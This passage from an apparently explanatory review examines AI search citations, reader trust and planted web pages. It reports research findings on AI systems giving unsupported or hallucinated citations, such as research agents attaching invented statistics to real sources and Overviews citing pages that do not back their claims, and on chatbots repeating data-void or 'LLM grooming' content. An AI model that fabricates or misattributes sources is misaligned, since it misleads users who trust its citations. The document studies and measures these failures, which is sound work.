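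Aral and colleagues' audit used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts sites into broad classes. Xu and colleagues' audit used PC1, a continuous score that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. PC1 gives Reuters 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407, so it can distinguish between two news sites that would fall into the same class.

However, the measures alone do not explain the disagreement. When Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, Overviews still scored 0.11 points higher. This check is not fully independent, because PC1 is partly based on those ratings. A separate measure, based on how news sites link to one another, showed no significant difference.

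The result depends heavily on which ordinary links the Overview is up against:

| First-page links included | Sites cited in Overviews | First-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

About half of all first-page links led to social media and similar sites, compared with 14 per cent of Overview citations. Overviews therefore compare well with the whole page, but slightly worse with the few links at the top, which people are most likely to open. The audits also covered different searches. Aral and colleagues sent a fixed set of queries from many countries, while Xu and colleagues used trending queries in the United States a year or more later, and Google changed its system in the meantime. PC1 covers only 60 per cent of the Overview citations and 49 per cent of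 the first-page links, so neither average describes all the sources.

### Whether good citations mean accurate answers

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources had little to do with whether those sources supported its claims. They did not test whether either one makes an answer more accurate. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) did so for medical questions, in *Does the Citation Matter?*

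In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians have listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Google returned an Overview for 96.4 per cent of them. The researchers then measured three things:

- **Source quality**, with two checklists for health websites. One, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), covers authorship, references, dates and disclosure of funding. The other, HONcode, looks for a qualified author or institution and for advice that complements a doctor's.
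- **Support**, with HallOumi, the model that Oumi used in its test of Google.
- **Accuracy and completeness**, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' lists.

The Overviews cited commercial health sites such as WebMD more often, while academic and government sites appeared more often among the first five ordinary results. The ordinary results scored higher on four of six quality criteria. The differences were small, much as in Xu and colleagues' comparison with the first five links.

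After correcting for HallOumi's mistakes, the researchers found that the cited pages supported about 57 per cent of the statements it could check. Factual claims without any citation made up 21 per cent of all statements. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, which counts these as unsupported, citation recall is about 40 per cent. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

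The 57 per cent is far below Xu and colleagues' 89 per cent. The medical questions were longer and harder, and the judges were different models. The medical study also divided its Overviews into statements that averaged roughly 40 words, while Grok judged single facts. If a statement contains five facts and each independently has an 89 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is only 56 per cent.

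Support had almost no relationship with accuracy and completeness, with a rank correlation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Source quality predicted them only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.10 for HONcode and −0.05 for the JAMA checklist. Overviews without citations earned 40.4 per cent of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2 per cent.

Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. The web pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus. Gemini may answer mostly from its parameters, or it may write the answer first and then find citations to match, as GopherCite was designed to do. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

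Measurement noise could also hide a relationship. HallOumi had only about four statements to check per Overview and often disagreed with people. Also, 89 per cent of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content, and a citation cannot support something the answer leaves out. With more than 3,000 Overviews, a strong relationship would probably have shown up anyway, but a modest one might not have. For short, single questions, the correlation with support rose to 0.06.

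For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 per cent of the Overviews contained such a claim.

### Where research agents lose their citations

Many research agents pass text through a series of components, any of which could introduce an error into the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes individual chapters.

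The researchers checked each component's sentences against the text which that component had received. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, looks for supporting passages in the input. It then discards passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. Finally, it discards passages whose citations the sentence fails to carry over, and checks again. The point at which support disappears identifies the error:

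| Error | What the component did |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something that its input does not fully support |
| Reliance on uncited input | Used a passage that had no citation |
| Uncited output | Used cited passages but dropped the citations |
| Insufficient citations | Kept some of the citations but not all that the sentence needs |

To find the origin of a fault in the final report, the judge starts with the orchestrator and works backwards until it reaches a component that made an error. Results for 20 research requests were:

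| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Researcher's sentences with an error | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator's sentences with an error | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher makes errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet 84.7 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports are traced to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the tracing method works backwards from the report and stops at the first error it finds, so when both components have mishandled a claim, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator would therefore not necessarily remove all the errors traced to it.

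About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. MS-Agent's orchestrator sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes instead of a web page. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95 per cent of the errors were hallucinations, typically a precise but invented statistic attached to a real source. TrajectoryKit uses one small model for every role, while the other two systems use a stronger model for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they did not test it by swapping the models.

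Components that condensed one page at a time were the most reliable, with errors in 0.9 to 14.9 per cent of their output. AI-Q's searcher also writes summaries that combine all the pages from a query, and 62.0 per cent of the sentences in those summaries had an error. The team therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the pages instead of notes from AI-Q's researcher component. Separately, they tried adding an instruction not to use uncited information.

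On 50 requests, each change raised citation recall from 64.5 to about 70 per cent without noticeably affecting the reports' overall quality score. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be partly or wholly due to chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger for precision, which rose from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent with the excerpts. Both changes take little effort to try, and neither requires a citation reward like the one DeepRubric used in training.

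### Checking the automatic judges

Language models made most of these judgements, so researchers compare a sample of their labels with people's. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because two judges will sometimes agree by luck. In Agnoli and colleagues' check, HallOumi and human coders agreed on 81 of 100 statements. The people marked 67 statements as supported and HallOumi marked 54, so random labels in those proportions would agree about 51 per cent of the time:

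0.67 × 0.54 + 0.33 × 0.46 ≈ 0.51

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is

(0.81 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.61

The direction of the mistakes matters as well. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support and HallOumi did not. HallOumi therefore recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76 per cent) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9 per cent). If *a* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should report

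0.76a + 0.09(1 − a)

The figure in the full study was 47.1 per cent, which corrects to a true share of about 57 per cent. The correction relies on only 100 statements, so the margin of error runs from 45 to 69 per cent.

Xu and colleagues chose 20 claims with each of Grok's five labels so that the rarer labels were represented. People agreed with Grok's label on 98 of the 100 claims, and in the other two cases Grok had overstated the support. But 20 claims per label is a small sample, and a judge that makes no mistakes in 20 cases could still have a true error rate as high as 14 per cent. Errors in the "clearly supported" label matter most, because it covers most of the claims. If 5 per cent of those claims lacked support, the overall share of unsupported claims would be about 4 percentage points higher, and 11 per cent would no longer be a safe upper limit.

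Mistakes can also occur when an answer is split into claims, before any claim is judged. When people checked how Grok had split 100 Overviews, they found few badly formed claims, but Grok had left out 273 facts, about one in six. Nobody knows how many of those facts the cited sources supported.

Hirsch and colleagues gave their judge a harder task, which was to name the type of error as well as detect it. On 50 sentences, the judge matched the final human labels 76 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two people labelling the same sentences independently had a kappa of 0.71, so a perfect match was not a realistic target. All 50 sentences came from AI-Q, whose errors are mostly citation mistakes, so the check is weaker evidence that the judge can reliably identify TrajectoryKit's hallucinations.

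## How readers use cited answers

Nakano and colleagues warned that citations would make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on them too much. The warning assumes that readers trust an answer more when it has links and that few open the links to check. Experiments and browsing records now provide some evidence on both points.

### Links and trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment from the spring of 2024 in which 4,927 American adults read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Participants were randomly assigned to six groups, which saw the same text presented in different ways. After each answer, they rated its accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants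 also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Presentation, compared with a plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| With links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| As an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| With claims coloured by how well the web supports them | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| After an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| With the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

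Links raised trust, but by less than a tenth of the typical spread between ratings. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

Participants in the links group also saw some answers in which the researchers had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. A bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance, although the margin of error includes a drop about half as large as the gain from having links. People in this group spent about six seconds longer on each page than those who saw no links, and clicked slightly more. But even on the first answer they read, where they spent the most time, a bad link made no detectable difference.

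This part of the experiment varied only the links, so it tests whether people notice bad citations and provides little evidence about false answers. However, one answer happened to contain an error. Google's reply about government policies to fight inflation included measures that fight deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer and two others. This is the closest the experiment comes to what Nakano and colleagues feared, though a single answer is weak evidence.

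*The Rise of AI Search*, which shares two authors with this study, also reports that references increase trust. It appears to be based on the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication.

### Preferring answers with more citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied people asking their own questions. Users of a public website typed a request, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the better one. The researchers collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks and fitted a preference model that has the same form as WebGPT's reward model but also includes features of the answers.

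Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. The coefficient for number of citations was 0.209, so an answer one unit higher on the study's normalised scale would win about 55 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Users also tended to prefer longer answers. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which corresponds to about 58 per cent of votes.

For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also compared each cited page with the claim it was cited for. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations 0.273. If users were checking citations, irrelevant ones should have counted against an answer. But these are correlations in a fairly small sample, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled experiments to determine the cause.

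The preference may also depend on who is reading. The researchers whose judgements Hou and colleagues analysed slightly preferred answers with fewer citations.

### Noticing bad advice

Ratings and votes do not measure whether people act on a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI adviser that gave no citations. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. After each conversation, participants could change their answer. For each participant, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how far participants still followed the model.

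When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, models with a record of good advice persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and models with a record of bad advice 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Trust tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

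The researchers chose hard questions (students in a preliminary test got 47 per cent right, about the same as guessing) and told participants not to look anything up. The results therefore apply to readers who cannot check the answers. A reader of a cited answer can get some feedback on whether it is correct by opening the source, provided the source is right.

### How often people open the sources

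Few people click on the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. These people clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of their visits to search result pages with an AI Overview. The true share may be a little higher, because the researchers matched clicks only to the first three cited links and collected the result pages in April, by which time some had probably changed.

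People were also less likely to click on ordinary results when an Overview appeared. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits. But Google chooses which searches get an Overview, and some of those may need fewer clicks anyway.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as normal. The remaining 295 got Google's conversational AI Mode for every search, but many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so the researchers treat that group's results as exploratory.

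| | With an Overview | Without an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: visits with a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Pew: visits after which the person stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |
| Experiment: clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Experiment: searches with no click to an outside website | 72% | 54% |

In the experiment, Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements, by 38 per cent. The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have produced an Overview, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. More than 95 per cent of participants in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure.

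Only Overviews at the top of the page had the effect. However, position was not random, and Google may place Overviews lower when people are searching for a particular website.

In a later analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 per cent and found that links inside Overviews received about 8 per cent of all clicks. If that share applies to the 0.38 clicks per search, people opened a cited source about three times per 100 Overviews. That is more than Pew's 1 per cent but still very few, given that the cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims Xu and colleagues checked.

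The revised experiment did not support Google's claim that Overviews mainly eliminate "bounce clicks", where a person opens a page and leaves at once. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, about 18 per cent of visits ended within ten seconds whether or not people had Overviews, and time spent on the sites was similar. When the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, clicks rose for people who lost Overviews and fell for those who gained them.

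A second randomised experiment, from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, had similar results with 1,100 people over seven days. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* reports that hiding Overviews increased clicks to websites and did not detectably worsen people's experience of search. Google changed its page code during the experiment, so the extension hid only 51.1 per cent of Overviews, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the true one. The papers on both experiments are drafts.

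### What readers gain

Cited answers are arguably useful even if people rarely open the sources. Most short factual answers are correct, and they save readers the time of opening and comparing several pages. Pew's finding that people were more likely to stop browsing after seeing an Overview is consistent with this, though some may have given up without finding an answer.

A good citation also makes an answer easier to check, because it leads the reader straight to the evidence. In Li and Aral's experiment, people spent longer on answers that had links.

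Agarwal and Sen's two main groups gave similar ratings for satisfaction, the quality of the results and the ease of finding information. If Overviews saved people a lot of effort, the group that lost them should have found searching harder. A survey after two weeks could miss a saving of a few seconds per search, so the similar ratings are better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Satisfaction ratings also can't show whether people found the right answer, since someone who believes a false answer may be satisfied with it.

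A direct comparison of AI search and ordinary search would assign people to one or the other, give them questions with known answers, and record their time and accuracy. Li and Aral mention earlier experiments that compared ChatGPT with Google, and others that compared AI search with ordinary search for shopping. They object that the two groups in such experiments read different information, so the results cannot show whether the AI format itself changed people's behaviour. This objection matters for a study of trust, but less for a developer deciding whether to release a product, because users get the format and the information together.

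### Designs that could help

Marking doubtful claims is one way to direct readers' attention. In their experiment, Li and Aral coloured claims orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and some answers also had green marks on claims with valid sources. Trust fell by 0.34 points more when people saw only the orange marks than when they saw both colours. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so it is unclear whether they doubted only the disputed claims, which may be the right response, or everything. People who saw marked answers also spent about five seconds less per page than people who saw plain answers, and had no links to open.

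Some evidence suggests that marks can help people find errors. Li and Aral cite earlier studies in which highlighting alerted shoppers to potentially misleading information and helped programmers spot faulty code written by a language model. The marks have to be accurate, though, because people also respond to meaningless signals. The researchers showed another group made-up percentages of users who had found each answer helpful. Low percentages reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, more than twice the effect of adding links.

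Quotations displayed with an answer, as in GopherCite, save readers from searching a long page for the relevant lines. They help most in spotting claims that the source does not support, and least when the source itself is wrong or one-sided, as with the answer that Red Bull gives you "wings".

A third option is to show where sources disagree. Google's Overview on the Bob Marley Museum gave one opening year even though its sources conflicted. If it had listed the different years, readers would have known to look further. *The Rise of AI Search* reports that people seek out and read a narrower set of views when a language model "speaks with one voice", which is a reason to show several.

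This narrowing may depend on the product. Before *The Washington Post* launched AI search in 2024, it showed some readers, chosen at random, an AI answer above the usual results. Each answer cited up to five *Post* articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an analysis of 37,561 readers, concludes that AI search made their collective attention more diverse. All the links led to *Post* articles, so the result may not hold for the open web.

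Showing both sides also does not guarantee better judgements, as Parrish and colleagues found when they gave people opposing arguments.

### Measuring the reader's accuracy

Developers usually report how often their system is right. They should also measure how often people are right after using it. Suppose the system answers a share *a* of questions correctly. Readers keep a share *k* of the correct answers, and replace a share *d* of the wrong ones with the right answer. Then

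reader's accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × d

The system with the higher accuracy can leave its readers worse off. Take two imaginary systems, the second of which makes its evidence easier to check:

| | System's accuracy | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers put right | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 91% | 99% | 10% | 91.0% |
| Second system | 85% | 98% | 60% | 92.3% |

The formula also shows why developers should be careful with warnings. If a system is right 91 per cent of the time, correct answers are about ten times as common as wrong ones. A warning that makes readers abandon one more of every hundred correct answers must therefore help them fix about ten more of every hundred wrong answers to break even. A rating can detect only a general fall in trust, which could make readers less accurate.

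To estimate *k* and *d*, a tester needs a set of answers that includes known errors, and readers with an incentive to answer the questions correctly, such as a payment for each correct answer. A control group using ordinary search shows whether the tool helps at all. The tester should also record which sources readers open and how long they take, since a small gain in accuracy may not justify a lot of extra time.

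A study that plants errors in cited answers should include some that readers can catch by checking the cited page and some that the page itself contains. To catch the second kind, readers have to doubt the page and look elsewhere.

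## Handling unreliable and planted pages

A false page leads to a false answer when the search returns the page, the model accepts its claim, and the answer cites it. Some of these pages contain jokes, mistakes or superstitions. Others come from people who want to change the answers AI tools give. A page can also contain instructions aimed at the model. This attack, called prompt injection, needs different defences.

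WebGPT sometimes went through all three steps on TruthfulQA. When asked "If you dream of doing something and make a wish, will you succeed?", GPT-3, which had no browser, replied that it had no comment. WebGPT drew on an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such failures happened. On the question about the broken mirror, WebGPT sensibly answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. The researchers suspect that training on ELI5 had not prepared the model for questions designed to attract bad answers, and they suggest adding such questions to the training.

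### Questions that assume something false

A user's question can itself lead to errors if it assumes something false. In Nakano and colleagues' 60-question experiment, questions that took a false belief for granted, such as one asking where the Roman emperor Nero lived after faking his death, tended to get less accurate answers than sceptical or neutral questions.

The researchers marked an answer inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main or specific claims. They also recorded whether each answer supported or rejected the belief. On this measure, the wording of the question made no clear difference, and models of all three sizes rejected the belief more often than they supported it. The two results are compatible because a model asked for details that don't exist, such as Nero's later address, may reject the myth and still add claims that nobody can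 verify.

With 20 questions of each kind, the experiment could detect only very large effects. If half the answers to neutral questions were inaccurate, about 80% of the answers to affirming questions would have to be inaccurate before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing three models helps only a little, because all three answered the same questions.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found a much larger effect in chatbots with web search. In February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News reports in six languages and gave them to six chatbots. In a separate test, they subtly changed a fact assumed by each of the English questions from four days. Chatbots that had answered 88 to 96 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly answered only 19 to 70 per cent of the altered ones correctly.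 The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false assumption 64 per cent of the time.

Detecting a false assumption was not enough to get the right answer. The chatbot that detected false assumptions most often (80 per cent of the time) came second in accuracy. The most accurate chatbot detected them only 59 per cent of the time, but was better at finding the right report.

Each chatbot answered only 100 altered questions, so its score has a margin of error of up to 10 points, far too small to explain the drop. Suzgun and colleagues regard the test as a probe of the chatbots' weaknesses, not an estimate of their everyday performance. The test shows that a chatbot can give a false answer without reading a false page, since the assumption came from the question.

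### How a false page gets retrieved

In the main test, more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' errors occurred because they retrieved the wrong source or found nothing relevant. When a chatbot found the right report, it nearly always answered correctly. Many of the wrong sources were real articles about a similar event with slightly different details. A chatbot that follows its sources this closely will also repeat false claims from a page it retrieves, so its accuracy depends heavily on which pages the search returns.

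*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) describes how commercial AI search engines choose pages, based on about 158,000 answers to commercial questions on home internet in the United States and the niche market for business software from small vendors. The engines rewrite each question into several new queries, rank pages by how closely they match those queries in meaning, and cite mostly from the top of the list. Their rankings differ from Google's and Bing's. A close match shows that a page is about the right subject, but a false page can match as closely as a true one.

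A false page is most likely to influence an AI search answer when its topic has little reliable coverage, which researchers call a data void. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers created ten data voids by inventing harmless topics, such as a product and a place, and posted about them publicly. They then asked ten AI search platforms three questions about each topic every day for a week, collecting 2,100 answers.

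Six of the ten platforms picked up the invented material about one topic, an abstract concept, and it appeared in about 35 per cent of the 210 answers on that topic. No platform picked up the material about another topic, apparently because they misread its name or rewrote it into something else. DeepSeek did not cite any of the invented material. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that four tools that search the English-language web cited the made-up concept, while most other topics were not picked up.

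The researchers counted a topic as a success if even one of its 210 answers cited a post or repeated its distinctive details. This is a low bar. If each answer independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the topic would still succeed 88 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.99²¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

The share of answers affected is therefore more informative than the share of topics affected. But it applies only to subjects that no legitimate page discusses, so it does not show how easily a planted post could displace good pages on a well-covered subject.

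### What makes a page convincing to a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which web pages a model follows when pages disagree. They used disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer. They gave a model two real web paragraphs, one for each side, and recorded which one its answer agreed with. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and tested each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these tests in which the model's answer agreed with it.

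Relevance to the question affected the win rate much more than style did. Paragraphs edited to look more relevant, without changing their argument, won considerably more often. Adding scientific references, which people tend to find convincing, made no difference or slightly lowered the win rate. When the models rated how convincing a paragraph was from 1 to 5, their ratings also had little to do with its win rate.

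Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on paragraphs without a web address, date or heading, so the models could judge a government agency or a personal blog only by its writing. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that human researchers use a page's origin as one of their main shortcuts, along with its style and references. Wan and colleagues' results therefore apply best to systems that give the model only a page's text.

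*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether models become less confident when given evidence that points away from the correct answer. Their confidence tended to fall, but the change was not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o, when asked to state its confidence in words, became both less confident and less accurate. Some of the questions covered science and trivia that the models already knew, where it is reasonable to stay confident in a correct answer.

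Earlier studies that Wan and colleagues cite found that models usually accept retrieved text even when it contradicts what they learned in training. Whether a model does so may depend on how well it knows the subject. A model knows little about an obscure company or yesterday's news, so it has little to check a false page against.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network was aimed more at chatbots than at people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

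NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from a Moscow-based network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 per cent of their answers and debunked them in 48 per cent.

Seven weeks later, an academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. The researchers entered each of 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim, 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

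The researchers blame data voids for most of the citations, because of which prompts produced them:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 5 taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| 5 about very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| 3 about false claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |

The chatbots never cited Pravda on well-known claims, for which good articles were available, but there was often little besides Pravda to find on obscure ones.

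Several differences could explain the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. The academic researchers argue that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They could not check this fully because NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the researchers did not. Its report was widely publicised before the researchers ran their test, so the companies may have already blocked some of the sites.

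The academic study's 416 answers came from repeating only 13 prompts, so different prompts could change the rates substantially. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers, well above the average, and its answers to the same prompt differed in 17 per cent of cases. Both studies deliberately used prompts about Russian disinformation, so neither measures how often an ordinary user would see it.

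The two explanations conflict less than the dispute suggests. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on many kinds of prompt, but they found such citations only on narrow ones. However, someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish claims that nobody else had covered, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. Their results show that good coverage of a topic protects answers about it, but are weaker evidence of what the network's owners intended.

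They also mainly tested pages that chatbots find by searching, but planted text can reach a model through its training data too. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit found the network's content in Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, along with signs that some models had learned from it. Presence in the archive is only weak evidence that a model was trained on the text, because developers filter the archive first. Removing a site from search results would not remove anything a model had already learned from it.

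A citation can mislead even when the answer does not endorse the page. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, about a third presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader could easily conclude that respectable sources disagreed.

### Pages written to promote something

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that does not exist. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools soon repeated the claim, according to his account, which SoylentNews reposted as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. This was another data void, since presumably nobody had written an honest ranking.

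Businesses have more to gain from influencing AI answers than journalists do. Writing pages so that AI search will cite them is called generative engine optimisation, and much of it is ordinary marketing, such as explaining a product clearly. Germain also reviewed dozens of cases in which people had used the weakness to promote businesses or spread misinformation. The BBC's investigation found examples that played down health concerns about supplements and others that influenced what Google's AI said about retirement finances, according to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian report on the BBC's follow-up. These cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common such manipulation is.

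Promoters have long used networks of websites and paid posts to persuade people that many independent sources agree. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps one such network, notes that this content can now have an effect without anyone reading it, because it can shape the answers that generative engines show to many people.

Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites research from Cornell Tech on why such a policy is hard to enforce at the source. Google called the change a clarification of what it already did, and told the BBC that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free". Even if accurate, that figure is an average over all results, and a question about an obscure product may have only a handful of relevant pages, all of them promotional.

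### Ranking pages by their source

Preferring reliable sources is the most direct defence. For WebGPT, Bing filtered the search results, and Nakano and colleagues instructed demonstrators and raters to favour trustworthy references. The researchers think this explains why WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3, but they did not test the model without these measures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

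A strict filter would exclude many honest sites. The credibility ratings that Xu and colleagues used covered only 60 per cent of the citations in Google's AI Overviews, so a system that accepted only rated sites would lose the other 40 per cent. Ratings of whole sites also work badly for platforms where anyone can post, because a planted post gets the same rating as everything else there. Some of the best publishers also restrict automated access. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the BBC does this, which can make its reports harder to retrieve than those of less careful outlets.

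Ranking can also favour some readers over others. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, the chatbots answered 79 per cent of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap may come from the test, which ran from servers in the United States and included many local stories in Hindi. Still, ranking internationally known sites higher would probably make it harder to find the local report that had the answer.

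### Why agreement can mislead

A careful reader checks whether other sources say the same thing. This works because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. If each source is *k* times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, then *n* independent reports change the odds that it is true to

odds after = odds before × kⁿ

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and k is 4. One report raises the probability that it is true to 80 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 98 per cent. But if two of the three pages copied the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent, and a model that counts each page as independent evidence would wrongly put it at 98 per cent.

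The Pravda network is an extreme case of copying. Its 150 sites republish other people's material, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original claim. Copying can also hide where a story began. Lawfare describes how false stories spread through fringe websites until AI systems that summarise the web repeat them.

An AI answer can look like a second source. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recalls finishing an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica when he began to think he had missed something major. He had found a fictional website belonging to a real company, and Google's unreliable AI answers added to the confusion. The phone numbers listed online for the supposed multinational oil storage company matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and an obstetrician's office. Asking another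 chatbot might not have helped, because it might have read the same website.

A system can look for copies by comparing the wording of pages, their publication times and the links between them, and count each group of copies once. A translation or a thorough rewrite can defeat a comparison of wording, and language models have made both easy to produce. A system that required several independent sources would also reject genuine stories that come from a single reporter or from one news agency report carried by many newspapers. Wan and colleagues' experiment does not measure how well models handle copies, because it always set one paragraph against just one other.

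### Using dates

Dates help when a page was once right but is now outdated, as when an AI Overview gave the 2025 finishing time for the 2026 Oscars. A system can prefer the newer page for facts that change, such as who holds an office. But this preference also helps anyone who has just published something false. Germain's article affected AI answers by the next day.

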